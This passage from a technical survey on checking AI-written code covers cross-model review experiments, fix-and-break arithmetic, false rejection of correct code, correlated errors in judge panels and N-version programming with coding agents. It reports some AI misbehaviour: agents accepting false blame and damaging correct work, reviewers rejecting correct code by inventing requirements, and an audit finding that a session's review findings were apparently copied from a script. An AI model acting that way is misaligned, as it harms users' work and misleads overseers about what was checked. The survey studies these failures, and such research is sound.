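where $c$ is a constant and $\Gamma_T$ measures the uncertainty that running code can reduce, such as how a software library behaves. If $\Gamma_T$ levels off, the first term divided by $T$ shrinks as the rounds go on. The second term adds the same shortfall, $\Delta$, in every round, because no amount of running code reveals which meaning the user intended.

They estimated $\Delta$ by comparing a model that received the official tests with one that had to write its own. After ten rounds, the gap was 30.7 percentage points on the benchmark with many software libraries and 16.1 on the quantum-programming benchmark. It was close to zero on coding puzzles whose descriptions include sample inputs and answers. The gap was 5.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, where they used a different model.

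Ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain these gaps. Two other models improved a great deal with the official tests but hardly at all with their own. The requests were equally ambiguous for every model, so some of the gap must come from badly written tests. Clearer requests also helped. When the researchers added descriptions and examples based on the official tests to the quantum-programming tasks, the gain over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

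A system can sometimes detect ambiguity and ask the user about it. Menet and colleagues suggest asking when a model's later programs keep behaving differently from one another, and this signal gave roughly the right $\Delta$ on two benchmarks. A misreading shared by all the agents would not produce this signal. For example, if they all misread the trimmed mean as dropping every copy of the highest score, their programs agree, their tests pass and the system does not ask.

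Security flaws can also go undetected when the tests are correct and the programs pass them. Suppose one program builds a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed, and another passes the text to the database safely. Both give the same results on ordinary input, so CodeT groups them together and may return either. A tester can catch the flaw only if it comes up with the attack and writes it as a test.

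Tests, however thorough, can't distinguish a readable program from a tangled one that behaves the same way. An agent or a person has to read the code to choose between them.

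## Experiments on one model reviewing another model's code

A reviewer that reads a program without running it can notice problems that tests miss, but it may also break code that was already right. Experiments on this kind of review therefore have to count the errors a reviewer introduces as well as the ones it removes.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in July with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They used 116 medium and hard competition problems from LiveCodeBench, all released after the models' training data ended. The writer drafted a complete Python program. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It returned either the draft or a corrected version as the final program. Hidden tests scored both the draft and the final program.

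The six conditions were each model working alone, each reviewing the other's draft, and each reviewing its own draft. In the table, "fixed" is the number of failing drafts that passed after review, and "broken" is the number of passing drafts that failed after review.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed | Fixed | Broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | | $0.19 | 39 s |
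| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | | | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

Reviews by Claude and by GPT-5.5 itself both significantly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5's reviews significantly worsened Claude's drafts. For GPT-5.5's drafts, Claude's reviews cost about $1.40 per net fix and GPT-5.5's own reviews about $0.95. Claude working alone passed slightly more often than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost, so it was the better option when either model could be the writer.

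Xiang and colleagues also read some of the changed programs. Helpful reviews tended to fix one flaw and keep the rest of the draft, while harmful ones tended to discard a working design. On one problem, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's correct method for finding a running median with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues did not measure how common such rewrites were. The prompt may have made them more likely, since it required a complete program every time and had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing. Adding that step might not be enough, because one of the two models in Ali's experiments replaced every correct proposal even when it had an explicit option to keep it.

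In at least one of the 26 fixes, Claude removed formatting marks around GPT-5.5's code that had stopped the test script from reading it, but did not improve the program's logic. Xiang and colleagues do not report how many other fixes were like this. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a similar problem in experiments where models revise their own answers. Almost all of the swing between apparent gains and losses came from whether a program could extract the answer, and very little from better or worse reasoning.

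### When a review helps

Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are correct before review. The fix rate $f$ is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer repairs, and the break rate $b$ is the share of correct drafts that it spoils. After review, the correct programs are the correct drafts that survived plus the wrong drafts that the reviewer repaired:

$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)f.$$

Subtracting $p$ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

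$$p' - p = (1-p)f - pb.$$

Review therefore helps only if $(1-p)f$ is greater than $pb$. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule for any step in which a model revises an existing answer. For the July experiment, it works out as follows:

| Writer | Reviewer | Fix rate | Break rate | Gain from fixes | Loss from breakages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26/33 = 79% | 5/83 = 6.0% | 22.4 | 4.3 | +18.1 |
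| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21/33 = 64% | 6/83 = 7.2% | 18.1 | 5.2 | +12.9 |
| Claude | Claude | 3/10 = 30% | 3/106 = 2.8% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3/10 = 30% | 13/106 = 12.3% | 2.6 | 11.2 | −8.6 |

The last three columns are in percentage points. They match the measured changes exactly because the rule is true by arithmetic, so it would match any experiment that scored the same programs before and after review. The rule is useful because it separates the reviewer's behaviour from the writer's starting accuracy.

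Dividing both sides by $(1-p)b$ shows that the fix rate must be more than $p/(1-p)$ times the break rate. This factor is 2.5 for GPT-5.5's drafts, 10.6 for Claude's, and 19 for a writer that is right 95 percent of the time. It grows with the writer's accuracy because a stronger writer leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct programs to break. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's correct programs, so it would have lowered the pass rate even if it had fixed all ten of Claude's failures. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect when models revise their own answers, and presents it as especially relevant to reasoning models that already get most questions right.

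A strong writer's remaining errors may also be harder to fix. Claude repaired 79 percent of GPT-5.5's failures but only 30 percent of its own. At the rates it achieved on GPT-5.5's drafts, reviewing its own would have added 1.3 points instead of nothing. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already checked its drafts more thoroughly, since it spent more than twice as long writing them. The 30 percent figure is very uncertain, though, because it is based on only ten failures.

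The change in accuracy alone doesn't show how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks correct ones. In a published test that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. It could have broken eight correct answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all nine wrong ones.

The rates also depend on which model receives help from which. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems with a worked solution to each by Mistral, another small model, in its context. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. When Mistral, which was weaker at arithmetic, saw Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 answers, got 10 wrong that it had previously got right, and rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. The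 models solved the problems again without being told to criticise anything, so this was not review in the usual sense.

Material from another agent can lead a model to break more correct work in programming too. Reitich asked Llama to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the context also included material written by Mistral, Llama broke 100.

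When a reviewer returns a critique instead of a program, how often correct code gets broken depends on whether the writer accepts false findings. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested 14 recent models by blaming their verified work for failures it had not caused. The agents damaged correct work in up to 60 percent of runs. They could not check the accusation locally, so this is a harsher test than a review of code they could run.

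Newer models have since replaced both models in the July experiment. By November, Farrag (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* The July rates may not hold for these models, but the rule does, and it becomes harder to satisfy as the models writing the code improve.

### A different model or a better one

In the July experiment, the better reviewer was also the better writer, so the results can't show whether using a different model as the reviewer helps in itself. In October, Song (2026) examined this more directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by asking reviewers to list errors instead of fixing them.

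Claude Opus 4.6 generated ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them under ten conditions, with three reviews of each artifact per condition, for 900 sessions. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

In the main comparison, every reviewer started a new session and saw only the artifact. One review by Claude found 56 errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two reviews by Claude together found 64, or 42.7 percent. The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.

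This gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using different models. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews combined, so replacing one Claude review with one by GPT-5.4 would have raised the total even if both models tended to miss the same things. A fairer comparison is with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artifacts where no session failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. That difference of 4.1 percentage points could easily be chance.

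The overlap between reviews is also ambiguous. Two Claude sessions shared about 52 percent of the errors that either one found, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46 percent, and Claude and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash shared 37 percent. Lower overlap might mean that the reviewers had different blind spots, or it might mean that one of them found fewer errors, and Gemini Flash was the weakest outside reviewer. Claude and GPT-5.4 still missed many of the same errors. If they had been independent, their combined reviews would have found about 64 percent of the errors, which is more than they did find.

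On the Python modules, Claude in a new session scored higher than any outside model, mainly because fewer of its findings were false alarms. All the outside models did better than Claude on the tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. Outside reviewers also made mistakes, such as claiming that a real tool did not exist because they did not know about it.

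The records are a serious weakness. Song audited all 900 sessions and reports these problems:

- The 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work have no raw output. Another Claude session had copied the results into files, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp.
- In one run, 92 percent of the findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that they came from a review, and excluded the run.
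- Fourteen sessions with outside models had failed, but an earlier analysis had scored them as reviews that found nothing. Song excluded these as well.
- GPT-5.4 could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory that was. None of its findings mention the answer key, but this does not rule out access to it.

The scoring may favour the mixed pair too. The matching program compares words in the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Song did not check the matches by hand, and a finding on the right line can count even if it describes a different problem. The headline figures also come from the first run, when Claude found 56 errors; it found 37 and 29 in the other two runs. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found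 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

The mixed pair is therefore plausibly better than two Claude reviews, but how much better is uncertain. The experiment gives little reason to prefer a second review by a different model over one by the stronger model.

### Hiding the conversation and the request

Developers can make a reviewer more independent without changing the model. If a model writes and reviews a program in the same conversation, the user's instructions, its own reasoning and all its earlier decisions are still in context during the review. It may treat those decisions as settled and defend them, or go along with what the user seems to want. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) proposes starting a new session that contains only the work under review and the review instructions. The paper cites research by Ken Tsui in which models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected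 the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else.

The company GA technologies already uses fresh-context review. Its own review system starts each reviewer subagent without the main agent's conversation history, according to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026).

Song tested the idea with Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 30 artifacts. The scores below are F1, which here combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.

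| What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 28.6% |
| Original conversation, first review | 27.1% |
| New session, artifact and original request | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.7% |

The new session with only the artifact did significantly better than a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than the first review in that conversation or a new session that included the request. An earlier version of the paper reported that the artifact-only session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew the broader claim after finding that it came from the first run, the only one in which the artifact-only session ranked first.

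Language may account for some of the difference in the remaining result, because reviews in the new session were in English and those in the original conversation were in Korean. The data support using a new session for a second review, but they do not show that this works better than a single review in the original session.

Hiding the original request from the reviewer is a separate choice. A reviewer that sees the request may check the artifact against it item by item and overlook faults that the request does not mention. In the October experiment, withholding the request raised F1 from 24.0 to 27.0 percent for Gemini Flash and from 26.8 to 29.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4's score barely changed (32.3 and 32.1 percent). Song did not test these changes for significance, and Gemini Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if the failed sessions are scored as zero.

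Code reviewers usually need to see the user's request. In the trimmed-mean example, a program that drops every copy of the highest score is wrong only because the user asked to drop one, and a reviewer who has not seen the request cannot know that. It would be sensible to show the reviewer the request but not the writer's reasoning.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested what else a reviewer needs, using GPT-5.4's attempts to fix real problems in open-source projects. Most of the model's defective patches left something out. One was supposed to make the web framework Django reject any value other than `True` or `False`. It checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still got through.

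Reviewers often missed such omissions when they saw only the request and the patch, because a patch doesn't show what is missing. A small Llama model accepted all nine omissions in one set. Showing reviewers the full record of the writer's work did not help much. None of the six reviewers achieved its best balance of catches and false rejections with that record, and one caught only 17 percent of the omissions.

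Guo and colleagues then gave reviewers an organised list of requirements and possible gaps that nobody had checked. With this list, GPT-4.1 caught 91 percent of defective patches but also rejected 86 percent of acceptable ones.

Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures when they got the results of the official tests. Those tests also determined which patches counted as correct, so the improvement shows only that reviewers can use a decisive answer when given one. A version that relied on generated tests and automatic code analysis caught 76 percent of GPT-5.4's defective patches but also rejected 66 percent of its acceptable ones.

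### Rejecting correct code

A high rate of false rejection matters most when a rejection blocks a program or triggers a rewrite. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this rate with five models on three sets of short Python programs, each with a correct and a defective version. One prompt required only a yes-or-no answer on whether the program met its description. Another also required an explanation, and the fullest prompt required the answer, an explanation of any rejection, and a corrected program.

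Having to explain the verdict and supply a fix made most of the models stricter. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26.2 percent of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5 percent when it also had to explain, and 73.2 percent when it had to supply a fix as well. In nearly half of all false rejections, the models claimed there was a general error in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14 percent, they added a requirement that was not in the task description.

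Farrag repeated the experiment in November with six newer models, most of them small and fast, and added Java versions of the HumanEval programs. The models wrongly rejected 10.6 percent of correct programs when asked for only a verdict, 14.0 percent when also asked for an explanation, and 16.0 percent when asked for an explanation and a fix. The rate rose in the same way in the original study, but was far higher there.

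Some of the programs labelled correct were defective. On MBPP, the original checking code defined the tests but never ran them. The 533 MBPP pairs also contained only 91 distinct programs labelled correct, so one faulty program could count against a reviewer several times. Farrag removed programs that failed stronger tests, then found defects in another 79 that had passed them. One of these was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, although 7 does not divide 6!, which is 720. The benchmark counted it as an error when a reviewer correctly rejected this program.

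| False rejection | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, after stronger tests, with Java | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after the search for further defects | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The bad labels explain only part of the gap between the studies. With the same programs and scoring, Farrag's models rejected about a third as many supposedly correct programs as Jin and Chen's. Newer models are the likely reason, though the studies also used different settings and accessed the models differently. The rates in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. They also leave out programs that fail only on extreme numbers. Counting those programs as correct gives rates of 5.0 and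 8.7 percent.

Reviewers' explanations and fixes can be useful to developers. When reviewers correctly rejected a defective program, their explanation identified the planted bug 99.5 percent of the time, according to AI judges, and their proposed fix passed the tests 93.1 percent of the time. Fixes to correct programs were riskier, with 28.9 percent failing the tests or not running. That figure excludes programs later found to be defective and is based on only 57 programs.

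These figures give a rough estimate of what would happen if a system applied every proposed fix automatically. Reviewers using the fullest prompt rejected about 99.2 percent of defective programs, so the fix rate would be about 0.992 × 0.931, or 92 percent. The break rate would be about 0.059 × 0.289, or 1.7 percent. By the fix-and-break rule, review would help any writer whose code is correct less than about 98 percent of the time.

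That is much more favourable than the July results, probably because Farrag's defective programs were short functions with deliberate bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared artificial bugs with real ones on the same 42 hardware designs. Twelve models together missed artificial bugs in 9 of 504 cases and real bugs in 28 of 504.

Mahmud's results may also explain why asking for an explanation did not make reviewers more accurate in the earlier experiments. Jin and Chen's prompt required the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. Mahmud found that asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points in three models that tended to reject too much. Telling the models to trace the logic step by step did not help when the verdict came first. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70 to 86 percent, mostly because it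 rejected fewer correct designs.

Stronger models may need less help from the prompt. With the fullest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8 percent of the programs labelled correct in Farrag's tests, compared with 18.6 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. These labels predate the search for further defects, so some of the rejections were justified.

Letting the reviewer run code did not eliminate false rejections. In a small additional test, Farrag gave the HumanEval programs to a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra that could run Python. It accepted none of the 157 defective programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. The agent used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it wrote its own fix and ran only that, so it did not test whether the submitted program had the fault it alleged.

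## Panels of judges and specialist reviewers: how many independent checks they give

A single reviewer misses defects and sometimes rejects correct code, so developers often add more reviewers. They can ask several models the same question, or tell each reviewer to look for one kind of defect. An extra reviewer helps only if it notices things the others miss. Software engineers hoped for a similar benefit from independently written programs, and two of them tested this in the 1980s.

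### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's output. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail on only about three inputs in a million.

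In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. It failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

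Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Other programs, when checking whether three points lie on a line, tested whether the angle at one point was zero but did not check for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that neither mistake came from the specification. They cautioned that they had tested only one small application, and that N-version programming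 might still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems, and each model wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 times would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes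 contain them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and a majority vote easily overrules one bad program. The remaining failures seem to come from a shared mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. If those 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, and a group failed there whenever at least two of its members did, the average over all possible groups would be 131 failures, which matches the measured figure. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so any one of them would have done better than the average group.

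### Wrong answers that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

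Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone who doesn't know the answer. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues' regression gives about 74 percent for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points on that leaderboard and seven on the other. A panel of the best available models may therefore make especially similar errors, even if every model comes from a different company.

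Shared errors also distort the results when one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a wrong answer passed whenever the judge had made the same mistake. They found that judges consistently overrated models weaker than themselves.

This measure of agreement does not apply directly to accept-or-reject verdicts, because two judges who are both wrong about a patch always give the same verdict. The measure that matters for a panel giving such verdicts is how often its judges are wrong about the same items.

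### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured this for a panel of nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. For all three, 100 people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two responses to a request.

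The table shows results for 1,000 items from each dataset. Effective votes are calculated with the formula explained earlier, and the other figures are percentages correct.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of the panel | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
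| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

For the last row, Kohli simulated nine judges that make the same kinds of errors as the real ones, at the same rates, but independently. The simulation for the three language datasets also allowed for some items being harder than others. The real panels fell short of these predictions by 7 to 22 percentage points. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

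The best single judge beat the panel on three datasets and came within 0.2 points of it on the fourth. That comparison favours the single judge, because Kohli picked that judge using the same scores. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a team without labelled examples would not know which to trust. But weaker members did lower the panel's accuracy. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges would have raised it.

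More sophisticated vote-counting closed little of the gap. Dawid-Skene and weighting judges by their accuracy closed at most 11 percent of it. A third method, which set the weights using the correlations between judges, closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2 percent. Adding judges also helped little, since five of the nine already provided 1.96 effective votes on average on MNLI. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94.

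Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35 percent of the human annotators chose the panel's answer. Reasonable disagreement can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel had its fewest effective votes on RewardBench, which has definite correct answers. Kohli also estimates that panels of people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That estimate is biased in people's favor, because it draws the panels from the same annotators whose majority defines the correct answer.

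All four datasets test language inference or preferences, and Kohli warns that judges' errors may be more or less correlated in code review. Shu (2026) provides figures for code in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*. Seven judges from seven companies read 3,241 solutions to short Python problems and said whether each was correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.28, and on a smaller set of harder problems it was 0.26. By the same formula, the seven judges provided about 2.6 effective votes on the first set and 2.7 on the harder one, somewhat more than the 2.1 that seven of Kohli's judges provided on MNLI.

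### Models from different companies

Choosing judges from different companies, a common way to try to make a panel more independent, made little difference in Kohli's panel. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven companies had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average for seven-judge panels.

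Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not help much. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of defective patches, and the correlation between these errors is $\varphi$. The chance that both accept the same defective patch is

$$p_1p_2+\varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent checkers would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each checker misses 20 percent of defective patches and the correlation is 0.36, both miss 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each checker's miss rate to 15 percent reduces it more, to 6.8 percent.

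Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 15 open models on true and false claims. For this comparison, they trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity instead of using its written verdict. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A more accurate second model is therefore likely to be a better choice than one that is merely different, as the comparison between Claude and GPT-5.4 reviewers also suggested.

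### Verifiers that each check one aspect

Another way to seek independence is to give the judges different jobs. Lifshitz and colleagues did this with a system that adds up approvals from specialised verifiers. They built 20 verifiers from two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The verifiers differed in what they checked, such as mathematical correctness, logic or facts, and in how they checked it. Some went through the solution step by step, while others looked for edge cases or answered directly. For each subject, the researchers kept the subset that worked best on practice questions.

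Eight models of different sizes each wrote 16 candidate answers per question. The table gives the average percentage correct across the eight models when the system chose a candidate by adding up approvals, taking the most common answer, or using a reward model (a single model trained to score answers).

| | Summed approvals | Most common answer | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 62.1 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
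| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 62.2 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 44.3 | 42.0 | 44.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 73.3 | 68.0 | 73.4 |

Accuracy usually rose as the number of verifiers grew, with gains of up to 10 percent for large models and 20 percent for small ones. Summing approvals also benefited more from extra candidates than the other two methods did. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.7 percent of the MATH questions right with one attempt. With 256 candidates, summed approvals reached 69 percent, while the other two methods levelled off at around 61 percent. Summed approvals did worse when compute was limited, because each call to a verifier used compute that could have generated another candidate.

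These gains could come from using specialists or just from checking each candidate many times. Lifshitz and colleagues tested this by replacing the varied verifiers with an equal number of calls to the best one. The table shows averages for the four commercial models they used as writers.

| | One attempt, no verifier | Best verifier, repeated | Varied verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 65.7 | 69.3 | 70.4 |
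| GPQA | 44.8 | 48.5 | 50.0 |

Repeating the best verifier achieved about three quarters of the gain from using different verifiers on MMLU-Pro and 71 percent of it on GPQA. Variety added another 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 on GPQA, but these differences could easily be chance because the tests had only 300 and 100 questions. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the four writers, the repeated verifier did better on GPQA, scoring 55 percent against 49. When Lifshitz and colleagues used all 20 verifiers without choosing a subset, the averages were 69.2 percent on MMLU-Pro and 48.5 percent on GPQA, about the same as when they repeated the best verifier.

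The results for programming were weaker. Choosing the solution with the most verifier approvals did no better on average than using a single reward model. GPT-4o, the strongest model at writing solutions, scored 94 percent with one attempt but 92 percent when the verifiers chose among 16 attempts.

### Four specialists looking for bugs

In those experiments, the verifiers chose among several candidates. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, Rajan (2025) used specialists for a task closer to code review, deciding whether a given program is defective. The system, CodeX-Verify, has four agents that check correctness, security, performance and style. The agents, which are not language models, search the code for known patterns and measure its complexity without running it.

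The paper reports that combining the four agents raised accuracy by 39.7 percentage points, from 32.8 to 72.4 percent. Rajan assembled and labelled the 29 test programs, 24 of which were defective. The 32.8 percent is the average for the four agents working alone. The correctness agent scored 75.9 percent on its own, higher than the four combined. The performance and style agents each scored 17.2 percent because they accepted every program, and so were right only about the five correct ones.

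Rajan tested all 15 possible teams and found that average accuracy rose with every added agent. But larger teams are more likely to include the correctness agent, and separating the teams with that agent from the teams without it gives a different picture:

| Number of agents | All teams | Teams with the correctness agent | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 75.9% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
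| 3 | 61.2% | 73.6% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 72.4% | |

Once a team includes the correctness agent, adding others lowers its accuracy slightly on average. Adding just the security agent to the correctness agent reduced the number of defects caught from 19 to 17. CodeX-Verify used a weighted combination of the agents' scores, with the most weight on the security agent's, so a good security score could offset a problem that the correctness agent had found. If any objection had been enough to reject a program, adding an agent could not have reduced the number of defects caught.

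The sample also had too few correct programs for accuracy to be informative. Rejecting every program would have scored 82.8 percent, better than any of the 15 teams. On a larger set of 99 programs, 70 of them written by Claude, the full system caught 54 of the 71 defective programs but also rejected 14 of the 28 correct ones.

The paper argued that the agents find different bugs because the correlations between their scores were low, from 0.05 to 0.25. But judges who are good at spotting defects should give similar verdicts, since they are responding to the same defects. If half the programs are defective and two judges are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.36. Very low correlations can mean that some agents detect hardly anything. Testing whether the agents' errors are independent requires comparing their verdicts on programs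 already known to be defective or not.

Rajan argues mathematically that several informative agents together give more information about whether a program is defective than any one of them does, if their observations are independent once the program's true state is known. Rajan acknowledges that the measured correlations cannot confirm this condition.

The usual unit of information is the bit, which is also a unit of uncertainty. If a share $p$ of programs is defective, the uncertainty about a program before anyone looks at it is

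$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

When half the programs are defective, the uncertainty about whether a given program is defective is one bit. A verdict's information is the average amount by which it reduces that uncertainty. Suppose a judge is right 80 percent of the time about both correct and defective programs. After its verdict, the remaining uncertainty is $H(0.2)$, or 0.722 bits, so the verdict provides 0.278 bits. A second, independent judge with the same accuracy adds only 0.182 bits, because part of what it reports is already known. A second judge that always repeats the first one's verdict adds nothing, even though it is also right 80 percent of the time.

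More information does not always lead to better decisions, because the rule that combines the scores may use it badly. On the 29 programs, the correctness and performance agents together scored 79.3 percent, the best result of any team. Adding the security agent lowered the score to 72.4 percent, a difference of two programs.

### Choosing a candidate and finding a defect

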